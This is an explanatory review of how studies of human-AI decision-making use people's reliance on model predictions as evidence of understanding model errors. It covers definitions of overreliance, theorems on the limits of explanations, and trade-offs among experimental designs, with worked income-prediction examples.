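# Using human trust and reliance on AI predictions to measure whether people understand model errors

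## What the measure is and where it came from

In studies of human-AI decision-making, people make a series of decisions while seeing a machine-learning model's predictions, and researchers record how they respond to each prediction. Many researchers also use these responses as evidence of whether people know where the model goes wrong. They reason that someone who follows the model's correct predictions and rejects its mistaken ones must have some idea which are which. The method is common in research on explainable AI, which develops tools for showing people how a model reached its output, because the developers hope these tools will help people catch the model's errors.

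Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, used a typical version of this measure. An online worker saw a table describing someone from 1994 US census data, such as a married 50-year-old man who worked 40 hours a week in an executive job. The worker guessed whether this person earned more than $50,000 a year, then saw the model's prediction. In one experiment, the prediction came with a bar chart, where orange bars marked the attributes that pushed it towards a high income and blue bars marked those that pushed it towards a low one. If the two answers differed, the worker either kept the first answer or switched to the model's, and then learned which was correct. The worker gained five cents for a correct final answer and lost two cents for a wrong one. Each worker did this forty times.

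A *model error* is a case where the model's prediction differs from the correct answer. *Understanding of model errors* means being able to tell, better than chance, which predictions are wrong or likely to be wrong. *Reliance* is the behaviour of adopting the model's prediction or letting the model decide. *Trust* is the attitude of expecting the model to serve one's aims under uncertainty, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the model was right and whether the person relied on it.

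| | Person follows the model | Person rejects the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| Model is wrong | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

*Appropriate reliance* usually means agreeing with the model when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong (the top left and bottom right cells). The *agreement rate* is the share of trials on which the final answer matches the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct (the whole left column).

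The table sorts only final answers, so a worker who had already settled on "above $50,000" and then saw the model make the same mistake counts as overrelying, even though the model didn't change the answer. Researchers who know the worker's first answer can sort more finely. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where either the person's first answer or the model's advice is right, but not both. A person who starts out right and gets wrong advice either keeps their answer (correct self-reliance) or switches (overreliance). A person who starts out wrong and gets correct advice either switches (correct AI reliance) or keeps their answer (incorrect self-reliance). "Overreliance" therefore covers fewer cases here than in the simple table, and rates from the two schemes are not comparable.

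Keeping causes out of the definitions also helps. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as an action, such as a programmer accepting AI-written code that contains a security hole. It also describes overreliance as the behavioural consequence of excessive trust, which is a further claim about its cause. A worker who accepts every output out of boredom overrelies whenever the model is wrong, even without trusting it. With large language models, the rows of the table are also harder to separate, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, because an answer can be partly correct or a matter of opinion.

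### Why researchers look at choices

Nobody can observe what a person believes about a model. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, notes that logs of ordinary use preserve what users say next but leave their private beliefs largely unobserved. Researchers can ask people directly, usually with a trust questionnaire. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, objects that a questionnaire captures only *perceived* trust. A person *demonstrates* trust by relying on the machine when something is at stake, and Miller cites experiments in which people's ratings did not match their actions. Zhang and colleagues gave much the same reason for measuring behaviour.

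Newer data support the worry. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, people who reported more trust in the AI followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425, which leaves over 80% of the variation in following unexplained. Within each explanation condition, the correlation was negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35, though the −0.17 was too weak to distinguish from zero). The overall correlation therefore probably reflects differences between groups of participants more than differences between individuals.

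People's choices to rely on AI don't always reflect what they believe about its errors. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) distrusted AI on mathematics ("It's terrible at math") but still relied on it: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". A researcher who saw only the late-night reliance would wrongly conclude that these students didn't know where the model was weak.

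Questionnaires sometimes pick up differences that people's choices don't show. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss four reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for either the correct answer every time or the wrong answer every time. On a fifth question, the assistant always argued for a false answer. Among participants who never learned the correct answers, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 48% and the always-right assistant 38%, a difference well within chance, but the two groups differed in how deceptive they rated the assistant. When participants received the correct answer after each conversation, ratings and choices moved together, and the always-wrong assistant's success fell to 21%, compared with 67% for the always-right one.

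A single question about trust is usually less reliable than a scale of several, according to the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), which also found that self-report is the most common measure in practice. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that scales suit attitudes and behavioural measures suit reliance, and that neither works well for the other purpose. Neither was designed to measure what people know about a model's errors.

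Choices are cheap to collect. Zhang and colleagues paid an average of $4.16 for a half-hour session with forty scored decisions. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler income task, in which participants each made eight decisions for $0.60 and took a median of 3.32 minutes. Each decision is recorded as following or rejecting the AI's prediction, so researchers don't have to transcribe anything or interpret free text.

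### From automation to explainable AI

The worry that people follow machines too much or too little is older than machine learning. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse meant relying on automation too much, which can lead operators to monitor a system badly, and disuse meant neglecting automation that could have helped. Abuse meant designers and managers automating a job without regard for the people doing it. They traced much disuse to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is, so the alarm keeps sounding when there is no danger and operators start to ignore it.

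Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), asked what part trust plays in these failures. Their cases included the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will further a person's aims when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, an operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on.

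Lee and See also defined three terms for how well trust fits a machine. *Calibration* is the match between the level of trust and the machine's real capability. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and *specificity* is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. Someone who correctly expects a model to be right three times in four has well-calibrated trust but may not know which predictions are wrong. Picking out individual errors requires trust that is specific to each prediction.

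The idea entered explainable AI through DARPA, the US military's research agency, which launched a programme of that name in 2017. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha wrote that the programme hoped to produce users who could say of a system "I know when you'll fail" and "I know when to trust you". Their evaluation plan put the user's assessment of the system's strengths and weaknesses under "mental model", meaning the person's working picture of the system, and put appropriate trust under a separate heading. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the same programme, already recommended testing people's mental models directly, by having them predict the AI's outputs and then interviewing them.

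In 2020, Zhang and colleagues wrote that success in AI-assisted decisions depends on a correct mental model of the AI's "error boundaries", the limits beyond which it is likely to err. They equated helping people form this model with calibrating their trust case by case, and they measured that trust by how often people switched to the AI's answer or agreed with it. They acknowledged that they had recorded behavioural signs of calibration but had not measured anyone's mental model.

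The terminology is still unsettled. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found the concept fragmented. One definition they discuss treats appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. The phrase is commonly used for only a pattern of choices. Inferring the ability from the pattern requires an argument, which a writer can easily leave out when using the same phrase for both.

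### Three things a person might understand

Chen and colleagues wrote that explanations are meant to guide people to trust a model when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong, so if researchers analyse "when and how often" people follow its predictions, "trust can reflect the human understanding of the model error". By "trust" they mean reliance here. They cited three studies that took this approach, including Zhang and colleagues', and a longer list of eighteen that used participants' agreement with the model as a step towards measuring how well they did the task.

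The statement belongs to a scheme that distinguishes three things a person might understand: the correct answer, the model's prediction and the model's error. In a diagram of the scheme, each dot is a case, positioned by two features such as age and education. A dashed line separates the dots by their correct answers, with high incomes on one side and low incomes on the other. A solid line separates them by the model's predictions. If the model were perfect, the lines would coincide. The region between the lines, where the prediction is the opposite of the correct answer, is the model's error. For a case *X*, *f*(*X*) is the correct answer, *g*(*X*) is the model's prediction, and the error indicator *z*(*X*) equals 1 when *f*(*X*) ≠ *g*(*X*) and 0 otherwise.

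A person can know one of these without the others. An experienced payroll clerk may know roughly where the dashed line runs but not what the model will predict. Someone who has watched the model for an hour may have learned that it predicts a high income for anyone with a master's degree, which is knowledge of the solid line, but still not know who actually has a high income. A third person might know only that the model does badly on graduates in their twenties, which is partial knowledge of the region between the lines.

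Researchers usually test people's understanding of the correct answer by scoring the accuracy of the decisions they make with the model's help. They test understanding of the model's prediction by hiding it and having people guess it, or by asking how the output would change if some feature of the case changed. They test understanding of the model's error by looking at reliance. Chen and colleagues arrived at these three categories by reviewing 32 papers (the table in their appendix lists 35) that used explanations to improve people's understanding and measured the result quantitatively in human participants. They knew of no quantitative behavioural measure outside the three, but they left out subjective measures, such as ratings of how useful an explanation felt.

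How often a person follows a model and when they follow it give different evidence of what they know about the region between the lines. Suppose a model is right on 30 of 40 cases, about the rate in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. One worker follows it on exactly those 30 and rejects the other ten. A second worker also follows it 30 times, on 22 of the correct predictions and eight of the wrong ones. Both have an agreement rate of 75%, and both may know how large the region is, but only the first has shown any sign of knowing where it lies. The workers differ in *discrimination*, which is how much more often a person rejects wrong predictions than right ones, apart from any general readiness to reject.

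Even the first worker's record can be explained in two ways. The worker may have learned where the model tends to fail, or may know a lot about incomes and never have thought about the model. When a task has only two possible answers and the worker can see the prediction, rejecting "above $50,000" is the same as answering "below $50,000". Chen and colleagues therefore treat measuring understanding of the error and measuring understanding of the correct answer as equivalent in that setting.

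## What must be true for reliance to reveal understanding

Suppose the model in the income task predicts that a 24-year-old with a master's degree earns more than $50,000, and a worker correctly answers "below". A researcher who concludes that she knew the prediction was wrong assumes that her choice followed from a belief, that the belief was about the model and not only about incomes, that she had another answer she could use, and that she was paying attention and wanted to be right.

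In Lee and See's model, beliefs lead to attitudes, then intentions, then behaviour, but any of these steps can fail. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people judge a language model's written reasoning, therefore asks participants first whether the reasoning contains an error and then how far they agree with the model's final judgement, because someone can spot a mistake and still agree. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) warns that programmers may accept suggested code for reasons other than trust. It adds that accepting suggestions can itself shape how capable they think the tool is, so behaviour can also influence beliefs.

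Payoffs can also give people reason to act against a prediction they believe. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. She scores 1 if the biopsy finds a disease, 0 if it finds nothing, and, say, 0.3 if she doesn't order one, so she does best to order one whenever the probability of disease is above 0.3. If the model predicts "no disease" and she thinks it is 60% likely to be right, she should still order the biopsy, because she thinks there is a 40% chance of disease.

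When there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects one is left with the other. When there are more, a person can think the model is probably wrong and still follow it. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023; a different Chen from the 2022 paper) had some participants guess which of five professions an online biography described. Suppose the model answers "professor", and a participant gives that a 40% chance and each of the other four professions 15%. "Professor" is her best guess, so she follows the model even though she thinks there is a 60% chance it is wrong.

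Inattention can make people seem to understand a model's errors better or worse than they do. A worker who rejects three in ten predictions at random will reject about three in ten of the wrong ones, and each of those rejections will look like an error she caught. Guo and colleagues also model a person who holds correct beliefs but chooses noisily, for example because she is short of time, and who therefore follows some predictions she has good reason to doubt.

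The assumption that the worker's belief is about the model is the hardest to check, because the other three can all hold even when the worker is thinking only about incomes.

### Beliefs about the answer, the prediction and the error

Chen and colleagues formalize this problem using the correct answer *f*(*X*), the model's prediction *g*(*X*) and the error indicator *z*(*X*). A person's beliefs about these are written *f*ᴴ, *g*ᴴ and *z*ᴴ, and any of them can be mistaken. She understands the model's errors to the extent that *z*ᴴ is close to *z*. A researcher can estimate this by asking her whether the model is wrong in each of many cases and counting how many of her answers are right.

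Her versions draw on what Chen and colleagues call task-specific intuitions, *H*. For someone judging whether a defendant will reoffend, *H* might include the belief that older people reoffend less. *H* excludes general abilities, such as telling colours apart in a chart.

A causal diagram represents these relations, with an arrow from each factor to whatever it influences. At first, most of the arrows between the person's beliefs have no settled direction. What she thinks the answer is may shape what she expects the model to predict, or the reverse. The *show* operation settles some of them. Showing the prediction makes *g*ᴴ(*X*) equal to *g*(*X*) and deletes every other arrow into *g*ᴴ(*X*). Once the worker sees "above $50,000" on the screen, her other beliefs no longer affect what she takes the prediction to be.

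This differs from selecting the workers who correctly guessed the prediction without seeing it. Those workers formed their views of the answer without help, whereas seeing the prediction may have influenced a worker's view.

### Tasks where people already know the answer

Chen and colleagues also use the operation to represent an assumption about the person. Showing her the correct answer, *f*(*X*), means assuming she already knows it. Whether that is reasonable depends on the task, and they borrow a distinction between tasks from *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020).

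In an *emulation* task, such as recognising objects in photographs or sorting articles by topic, human judgement is the standard and the model learns to imitate it. In a *discovery* task, the correct answers come from events in the world, such as whether a defendant on bail commits a crime, and people may be poor at predicting them. For example, Lai and colleagues used 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them real and half written by crowd workers who had only imagined a stay. A simple model classified 86.3% of unseen reviews correctly, while people reached about 60% after a tutorial on the patterns the model had found.

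Lai and colleagues note that the two kinds of task are ends of a continuum, because a model that emulates experts may be making discoveries from a novice's point of view. Asking whether people can give reasons for their answers doesn't show where a task falls on this continuum. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) points out that people can produce explanations even for incorrect labels and for tasks they do badly.

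Combining the kind of task with whether the person sees the prediction gives four situations.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Emulation** | She knows the answer but must guess what the model will predict | She compares the two and sees at once whether the model is wrong |
| **Discovery** | Any of her beliefs may influence the others | She knows the prediction, but her beliefs about the answer and the error may influence each other |

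When someone sees a photograph of a dog and the model's label "cat", *f*ᴴ(*X*) and *g*ᴴ(*X*) are both correct, so *z*ᴴ(*X*) is correct too. She would reject the label even if she had never used the model before. She could discriminate perfectly over a hundred photographs, rejecting every wrong label and accepting every right one, and still have no idea what kinds of photographs the model tends to get wrong, because reliance in this situation tests her eyesight and attention.

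According to the survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), researchers studying AI-assisted decisions mostly avoid emulation tasks because people who can already do the task have little to gain from help. But many discovery tasks contain easy cases, on which people are effectively doing an emulation task. In the income task, for example, a worker may be sure about a 55-year-old surgeon but have no idea about a 30-year-old self-employed man.

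### Which belief came first

When there are only two possible answers and a person can see the model's prediction, rejecting the prediction is the same as giving the other answer, so *f*ᴴ(*X*) and *z*ᴴ(*X*) determine each other. This also holds for degrees of belief. If a worker thinks there is a 30% chance that someone earns above $50,000 and sees the model predict "above", they must think there is a 70% chance that the model is wrong.

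With five professions, someone who knows that the biography belongs to a surgeon knows that the prediction "professor" is wrong, but someone who knows only that "professor" is wrong still has four professions to choose from. Hiding the prediction also separates judging whether the model is wrong from judging what the correct answer is, since a person can expect the model to fail on a case without knowing either its prediction or the correct answer.

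Because of this equivalence, a researcher can infer a worker's verdict on the model from her answer, but not how she reached either. Two workers can press "below" for different reasons. One thinks "a new graduate won't be earning that much" and concludes that the model is wrong, while the other thinks "this model overrates master's degrees" and concludes that the graduate earns less.

Chen and colleagues argue that when people see the prediction in a discovery task, researchers cannot use the experimental data to distinguish these routes without further assumptions. They also describe a third possibility, that the predictions might improve people's grasp of the task directly, as an answer key can teach a student who never considers whether it contains mistakes. This could explain better decisions that researchers often attribute to people having learned when to trust the model.

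The participants whom Chen, Liao and colleagues asked to think aloud took both routes. There were 26 of them, each working on either incomes or biographies, and the researchers found three ways in which they came to override the model:

- They had a strong view of the answer. One participant, who knew that some truck drivers earn well, announced that he was "going to ignore the AI prediction".
- They disagreed with an explanation, for instance because it gave too much weight to age.
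- They saw signs that the prediction was unreliable, such as the model's mistakes on similar people.

People often combined these, and the study could not isolate or measure the effect of each.

Its design offers a clue, because participants had earlier answered the same cases without the model. On the income task, each participant made eight decisions with a bar chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the prediction. When the model was wrong, participants gave the right answer in 6 of the 14 cases they had got right on their own, but in only 1 of the 25 where they had originally made the same mistake as the model. So in six of the seven cases where participants caught an error with the bar chart, they had already answered correctly on their own.

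For their other eight decisions, the same participants saw two similar people from the training data, with the model's prediction and the true income for each. They caught the model's error in 9 of the 18 cases where their initial answer had been right and in 6 of the 21 where it had been wrong. In five of those six, the model had been wrong about both similar people. It looks as if knowing about the model's errors led participants to a new answer. But if the model had predicted "above" for all three people, the display also showed that the two similar people earned below $50,000. A participant could have copied their incomes and ignored the model's record. The numbers are also small, and the researchers treat their quantitative results as exploratory.

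### What explanations can add

Chen and colleagues (2022) prove limits on how far explanations that come from the model alone can directly show people its mistakes. Most common methods produce explanations of this kind. They calculate how much each feature affected the output, build a simpler imitation of the model around one case, or find a small change to the case that would alter the prediction, all without using the correct answer.

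**Theorem 1.** When people can't see the prediction, an explanation that comes from the model alone can improve their understanding of what the model predicts.

The proof traces the arrows in the diagram. Without an explanation, only the case itself connects the person's guess about the prediction with the actual prediction. The explanation and the prediction both come from *g*, so seeing the explanation gives the person a new source of information about the prediction. The theorem concerns what is possible for someone who uses all the available information, and real people may gain nothing from the explanation.

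**Theorem 2.** When people can see the model's prediction, an explanation derived only from the model can't improve their understanding of the correct answer or of the model's error beyond what the prediction gives them, unless we make assumptions about their intuitions.

The proof is immediate for emulation tasks, because people who know the answer and see the prediction already judge the error perfectly. For discovery tasks, the proof uses a rule for determining independence from causal diagrams. Given the case and the model, the explanation is independent of the correct answer, and therefore of the error. The proof also assumes that *g*(*X*) is the best prediction the model can make, so the explanation can't contain a better answer that the model did not use. A person with no intuitions about the task then does best by following every prediction.

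**Corollary 2.1.** In discovery tasks, complementary performance is impossible without assumptions about human intuitions. *Complementary performance* means that the person and the model together do better than either alone.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who doesn't understand human language and has to sort articles by topic. The model labels an article "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that this string of symbols leads the model to predict "sports", as Theorem 1 allows, but not whether the article is about sports, because it doesn't know what sports are. If the alien follows every prediction, its agreement rate is 100% and its discrimination is zero.

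A software developer who sees the same highlight on a misclassified article is much better off because she knows what the article is about. Comparing that with what the highlight shows about the model helps her find the fault. In discovery tasks, people's partial knowledge can also help them find faults. They may judge that a feature, such as a defendant's race, is irrelevant, or that the model has a relationship backwards, such as treating more education as a sign that someone will reoffend.

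An explanation can also teach people about the task itself. The word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake hotel review, apparently because people who invent a stay mention the city when they can't name the street. A reader who works this out may use it to reject more of the model's mistakes without having learned where the model makes them.

### Testing the theorems

Guo and colleagues reach a related result from the opposite extreme, an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how cases, predictions and correct answers are statistically related. An explanation has no value for this person because it is a fixed function of the case and the prediction, and she already uses all the relevant information in both. Explanations can therefore help only people in between, who know something about the task but can't extract all the relevant information from the case on their own. Any claim that an explanation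 improved reliance depends on what its users did and didn't know.

Theorem 2 is weaker than it first appears, because the independence in its proof holds *given the model*, and people don't know the model's inner workings. Suppose the bars in an income chart nearly cancel out. The prediction may still be the model's best, but it could be right only 55% of the time, compared with 95% when all the bars point the same way. A person who has learned that close calls often go wrong can better estimate the chance of error, even if she knows nothing about incomes. So the theorem is safer to apply to yes-or-no judgments about whether a prediction is right than to estimates of how likely it is to be wrong. Few participants in Chen, Liao and colleagues' study noticed when the bars were evenly balanced, though.

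The theorems don't cover information that draws on correct answers as well as on the model. The similar people with their true incomes are one example. Chen and colleagues suggest another, reporting the model's accuracy when it relies on a particular feature, such as 90% when "Chicago" is important. A third is a *calibrated* confidence score. If 0.7 is a calibrated score for "above $50,000", then 70% of the cases that receive it really are above, and checking this requires the true incomes. Guo and colleagues likewise point out that a person who knows nothing about how cases or predictions relate to the truth can benefit only from an explanation that directly carries information about the truth, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

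So the alien can learn something real about model error from a calibrated score, but its choices may not show it. Suppose the model sorts 200 articles into two topics, with 95% confidence on 100 of them and 60% on the rest. It makes 5 mistakes in the first group and 40 in the second. The alien knows where most of the errors are, but even in the second group the model is right more often than not. If all mistakes are equally bad, the alien should still follow all 200 predictions, and it gets 155 right.

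If it rejects every prediction in the second group instead, it rejects 40 of the 45 wrong predictions (89%) and 60 of the 155 right ones (39%). Its discrimination is high, but it gets just 135 articles right, compared with the model's 155. An alien that understands the errors and wants to be accurate would therefore accept every prediction and look exactly like one that follows blindly. The corollary also holds here, since the alien never does better than the model.

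### When people have knowledge of their own

People usually have information that the model lacks, so even a perfectly calibrated score may not tell them when to rely on it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that in some situations people can't make the best decisions if they follow the sensible rule of becoming more willing to answer "above" as the score or their own confidence rises, even though the score is perfectly calibrated and their confidence is informative. The invented example below shows how this happens. The four combinations are equally common, and each cell gives the share of people who earn more than $50,000.

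| | Model's score is 0.4 | Model's score is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker leans towards "below"** | 10% | 80% |
| **Worker leans towards "above"** | 70% | 40% |

The score is calibrated, since the columns average 40% and 60%. The worker's leaning is also informative, because the rows average 45% and 55%. The best rule is to answer "above" only in the 80% and 70% cells, which is right 75% of the time. But to follow this rule when she leans towards "above", the worker must answer "above" if the score is low and "below" if it is high. Without this reversal, she can be right at most 70% of the time.

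If she leans towards "above", sees a score of 0.6 and follows the model, she will be wrong in 60% of those cases. A researcher would record this as overreliance, although she has read the score correctly. She just doesn't know how the model's errors overlap with her own.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the difficulty disappears if the true chance of "above" never falls as either the score or the person's confidence rises, a property they call *alignment*. Otherwise people have to learn the combinations of score and confidence from experience. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a learner who finds out the correct answer after every decision. It measures *regret*, the total payoff the learner loses compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. With *m* levels of human confidence,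 *n* possible scores and *T* decisions, the regret in the worst case grows at least in proportion to √(*mnT*). Under perfect alignment, a learner can keep it to the order of √(*mT* log *T*), which doesn't depend on the number of scores.

Five levels of confidence and ten scores make 50 combinations to learn. The 40 decisions in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would not have covered each combination even once. Poor reliance may therefore mean only that the session was too short for anyone to learn the pattern.

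Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show that Corollary 2.1 doesn't become a guarantee once people have useful knowledge. They consider any fixed rule that combines calibrated probabilities from two or more parties into one answer to a yes-or-no question. If the rule never does worse than the *least* accurate party in any situation, it must essentially always defer to the same party. Doing better requires something more, such as independence between the parties' predictions or data on how their predictions and the outcomes are related.

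The one exception is that a party who is completely certain, and calibrated, can safely overrule the other, so a person can correct the model's obvious errors. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because she may be right less than 95% of the time when the model disagrees. Correcting obvious errors is the safest way for a person to add to a model's accuracy, but it is weak evidence that she understands the model, because an error is obvious to her only when she already knows the answer.

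### Single cases and kinds of case

Chen and colleagues' theorems concern *local* understanding, or knowing the answer, the prediction or the error for the case at hand. *Global* understanding means knowing the functions themselves, including which kinds of case the model gets wrong. They note that this is often the real aim. A developer who sees an article about basketball labelled "politics" knows that the label is wrong, but she still needs to find out whether the model fails on every sports article that mentions a senator. Each prediction she sees can also change the intuitions she brings to the next article.

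A single decision to follow or reject a prediction can be evidence only of local understanding. Global understanding has to show in the pattern of decisions across kinds of case, but reliance studies usually give higher scores to a different pattern. Suppose the model is wrong about 24 of 40 graduates in their twenties and does well on everyone else. A worker who knows this, but knows nothing else about the graduates' incomes, should reject all 40 predictions. She catches 24 errors but also rejects 16 correct predictions, so she doesn't separate wrong predictions from correct ones within this group. An experienced payroll clerk rejects most of the 24 and few of the 16, because he can tell which graduates earn more. He scores better than she does, even though he may not know that the model has trouble with graduates.

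A worker who knows the model's weak spots should therefore reject its predictions more often for the groups where it is weak. If the worker can also tell right predictions from wrong ones within a group, that suggests they know the answers. Even the difference between groups can mislead. If the model predicts "above" for all 40 graduates, a worker may reject every prediction simply because they believe that young graduates earn little. The difference is better evidence when the model makes mistakes in both directions, because then no single belief about graduates' pay would lead someone to reject all its predictions.

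The model's error rate in the group also matters. If the model were wrong about 16 of the 40 graduates instead of 24, it would be right more often than not, so a worker who knew about the weakness but had no better way to judge these graduates' incomes would follow all 40 predictions.

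## Choosing what participants are asked to do

A participant who knows where a model is weak can show it only through the choices each trial offers. Most studies use one of four designs, which differ in what they record and how they distort behaviour.

| Design | What the person does | What it records | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the start | Sees the case and the prediction together, then answers | A final answer | The prediction pulls the answer towards itself |
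| Answer-first | Answers, sees the prediction, then keeps or changes the answer | An answer before and after the prediction | People stick to what they first said |
| Blind delegation | Decides, without seeing the prediction, whether to let the model answer | A decision to keep the case or hand it over | Reluctance to give up control |
| Asking outright | Says whether the prediction is right | A verdict on the prediction | The question hints that something may be wrong |

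In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's prediction. Four studies showed the prediction from the start, and at least two of those used both designs.

### Prediction first or answer first

Showing participants the AI's prediction from the start is quick, but it leaves researchers no unaided answer to compare with the final one. It also makes participants more prone to *anchoring*, in which people's judgements shift towards information they saw earlier.

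*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) measured how an AI's output influenced 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the output, and could then revise it. A red triangle marked every finding for which the AI's confidence was at least 60%. Because the AI's confidence is nearly the same just below and just above 60%, a sudden jump at that threshold in how often radiologists reported a finding would suggest that the triangle was influencing them.

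Among those who saw the AI's output first, the rate rose from 20% just below the line to 48% just above it. In the other group it rose from 25% to 40%. That group hardly ever revised a diagnosis, so most of its rise must reflect real differences between the findings. The first group's rise was 13 points larger, and that difference is a better estimate of the anchoring than the full 28-point rise.

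On findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who saw the AI's prediction first did slightly better when it was right (96% accuracy against 94%) and slightly worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With 19 people, these gaps are uncertain. If they are real, some radiologists missed errors that they would have caught by looking at the X-ray alone, and a researcher would underestimate their ability to recognise the AI's errors.

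In an answer-first trial, participants answer before they see the AI's prediction, so researchers can record their unaided answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then read the AI's prediction and explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show they had read it. Finally, they answered and rated their confidence again. A change in confidence can show that the AI influenced participants even when their answer stays the same. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), researchers also need the first answer to work out how well the person and the model could have done together.

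People may defend an answer once they have given it, though. The eight radiologists who answered first judged 10,560 findings and changed only 70 of their diagnoses. They revised about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's output, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether two photographs showed the same person, and in one condition revealed the AI's verdict only when it contradicted theirs. These people were more flexible, switching their answers 44% of the time. Researchers therefore can't use one standard adjustment to correct for people's commitment to their first answers.

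Answering first can also make people think harder. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that "cognitive forcing", a group of techniques that includes answering before seeing the advice, reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) suggests that people may also reject more correct advice. So low overreliance in an answer-first study is weak evidence of how the same people would behave if they saw the prediction from the start.

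People can still move a long way from an independent judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathologists' independent assessments with those they made with AI advice. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's figure, and they moved towards it both when the advice would improve their assessment and when it would make it worse.

### Blind delegation and asking outright

In blind delegation, the worker has to decide whether to let the model answer based on the case and what she knows about the model, because she can't see its prediction. If she thinks it does badly on young graduates, she can keep those cases for herself. But her decision also depends on how well she expects to do. If she gives the model a 55% chance of being right about a graduate and herself only 50%, she should hand over the case, even though she knows the model is weak there.

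People may also dislike handing over a decision. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants could choose between AI advisors or use none. They were more likely to use none when the AI would act for them than when it would only advise them on the same task. The number of decisions also matters. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) criticises experiments in which people decide only once whether to use an algorithm. A single decision can show a general preference, but researchers need repeated decisions to see whether people rely on the model selectively.

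A milder version lets people request the prediction. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's prediction about a pair of faces, and they did so on 27% of trials. They agreed with the AI more often when they had requested its prediction than when it appeared automatically. The researchers concluded that people asked when they were unsure of themselves, so requests may measure self-doubt more than knowledge of the model.

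Asking people directly whether a prediction is right comes closest to measuring their beliefs about error. If the task has only two possible answers, though, their verdict on the prediction adds no information beyond their own answer to the task. The response options also matter, as Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) showed in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, where people confirmed or modified an AI's assessment.

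In one study, 150 participants read witness testimony about three criminal cases. A fictitious AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and participants could confirm this or change it to high, medium or low. The AI agreed with the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. In the third case, 25 people kept the AI's wrong rating, 58 chose the rating that the testimony supported, and 67 chose "medium". Rejecting the AI's rating therefore did not necessarily mean that a participant had recognised the error. If the only options had been "high" and "low", the 67 who chose "medium" would all have been counted as either overrelying on the AI or correctly rejecting it.

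About half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment. In the third case, where the assessment was wrong, 49 of these 74 people were right at first, but only 32 were right after seeing it. Just ten agreed with the assessment, but it made many others less sure.

### Confidence scores and explanations in the income task

Zhang and colleagues combined answer-first trials with blind delegation. They recruited 72 workers for the income task through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and every worker gave an unaided answer before each choice about the model. The experiment had a 2×2×2 design, which means that it varied three things, each with two settings, and assigned nine workers to each of the eight combinations:

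- Half the workers saw the model's prediction before choosing between it and their own. The other half had to choose without seeing it.
- Half saw a confidence score, in the form of how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.
- Half worked with a model that ignored marital status, and they knew that they had this extra information.

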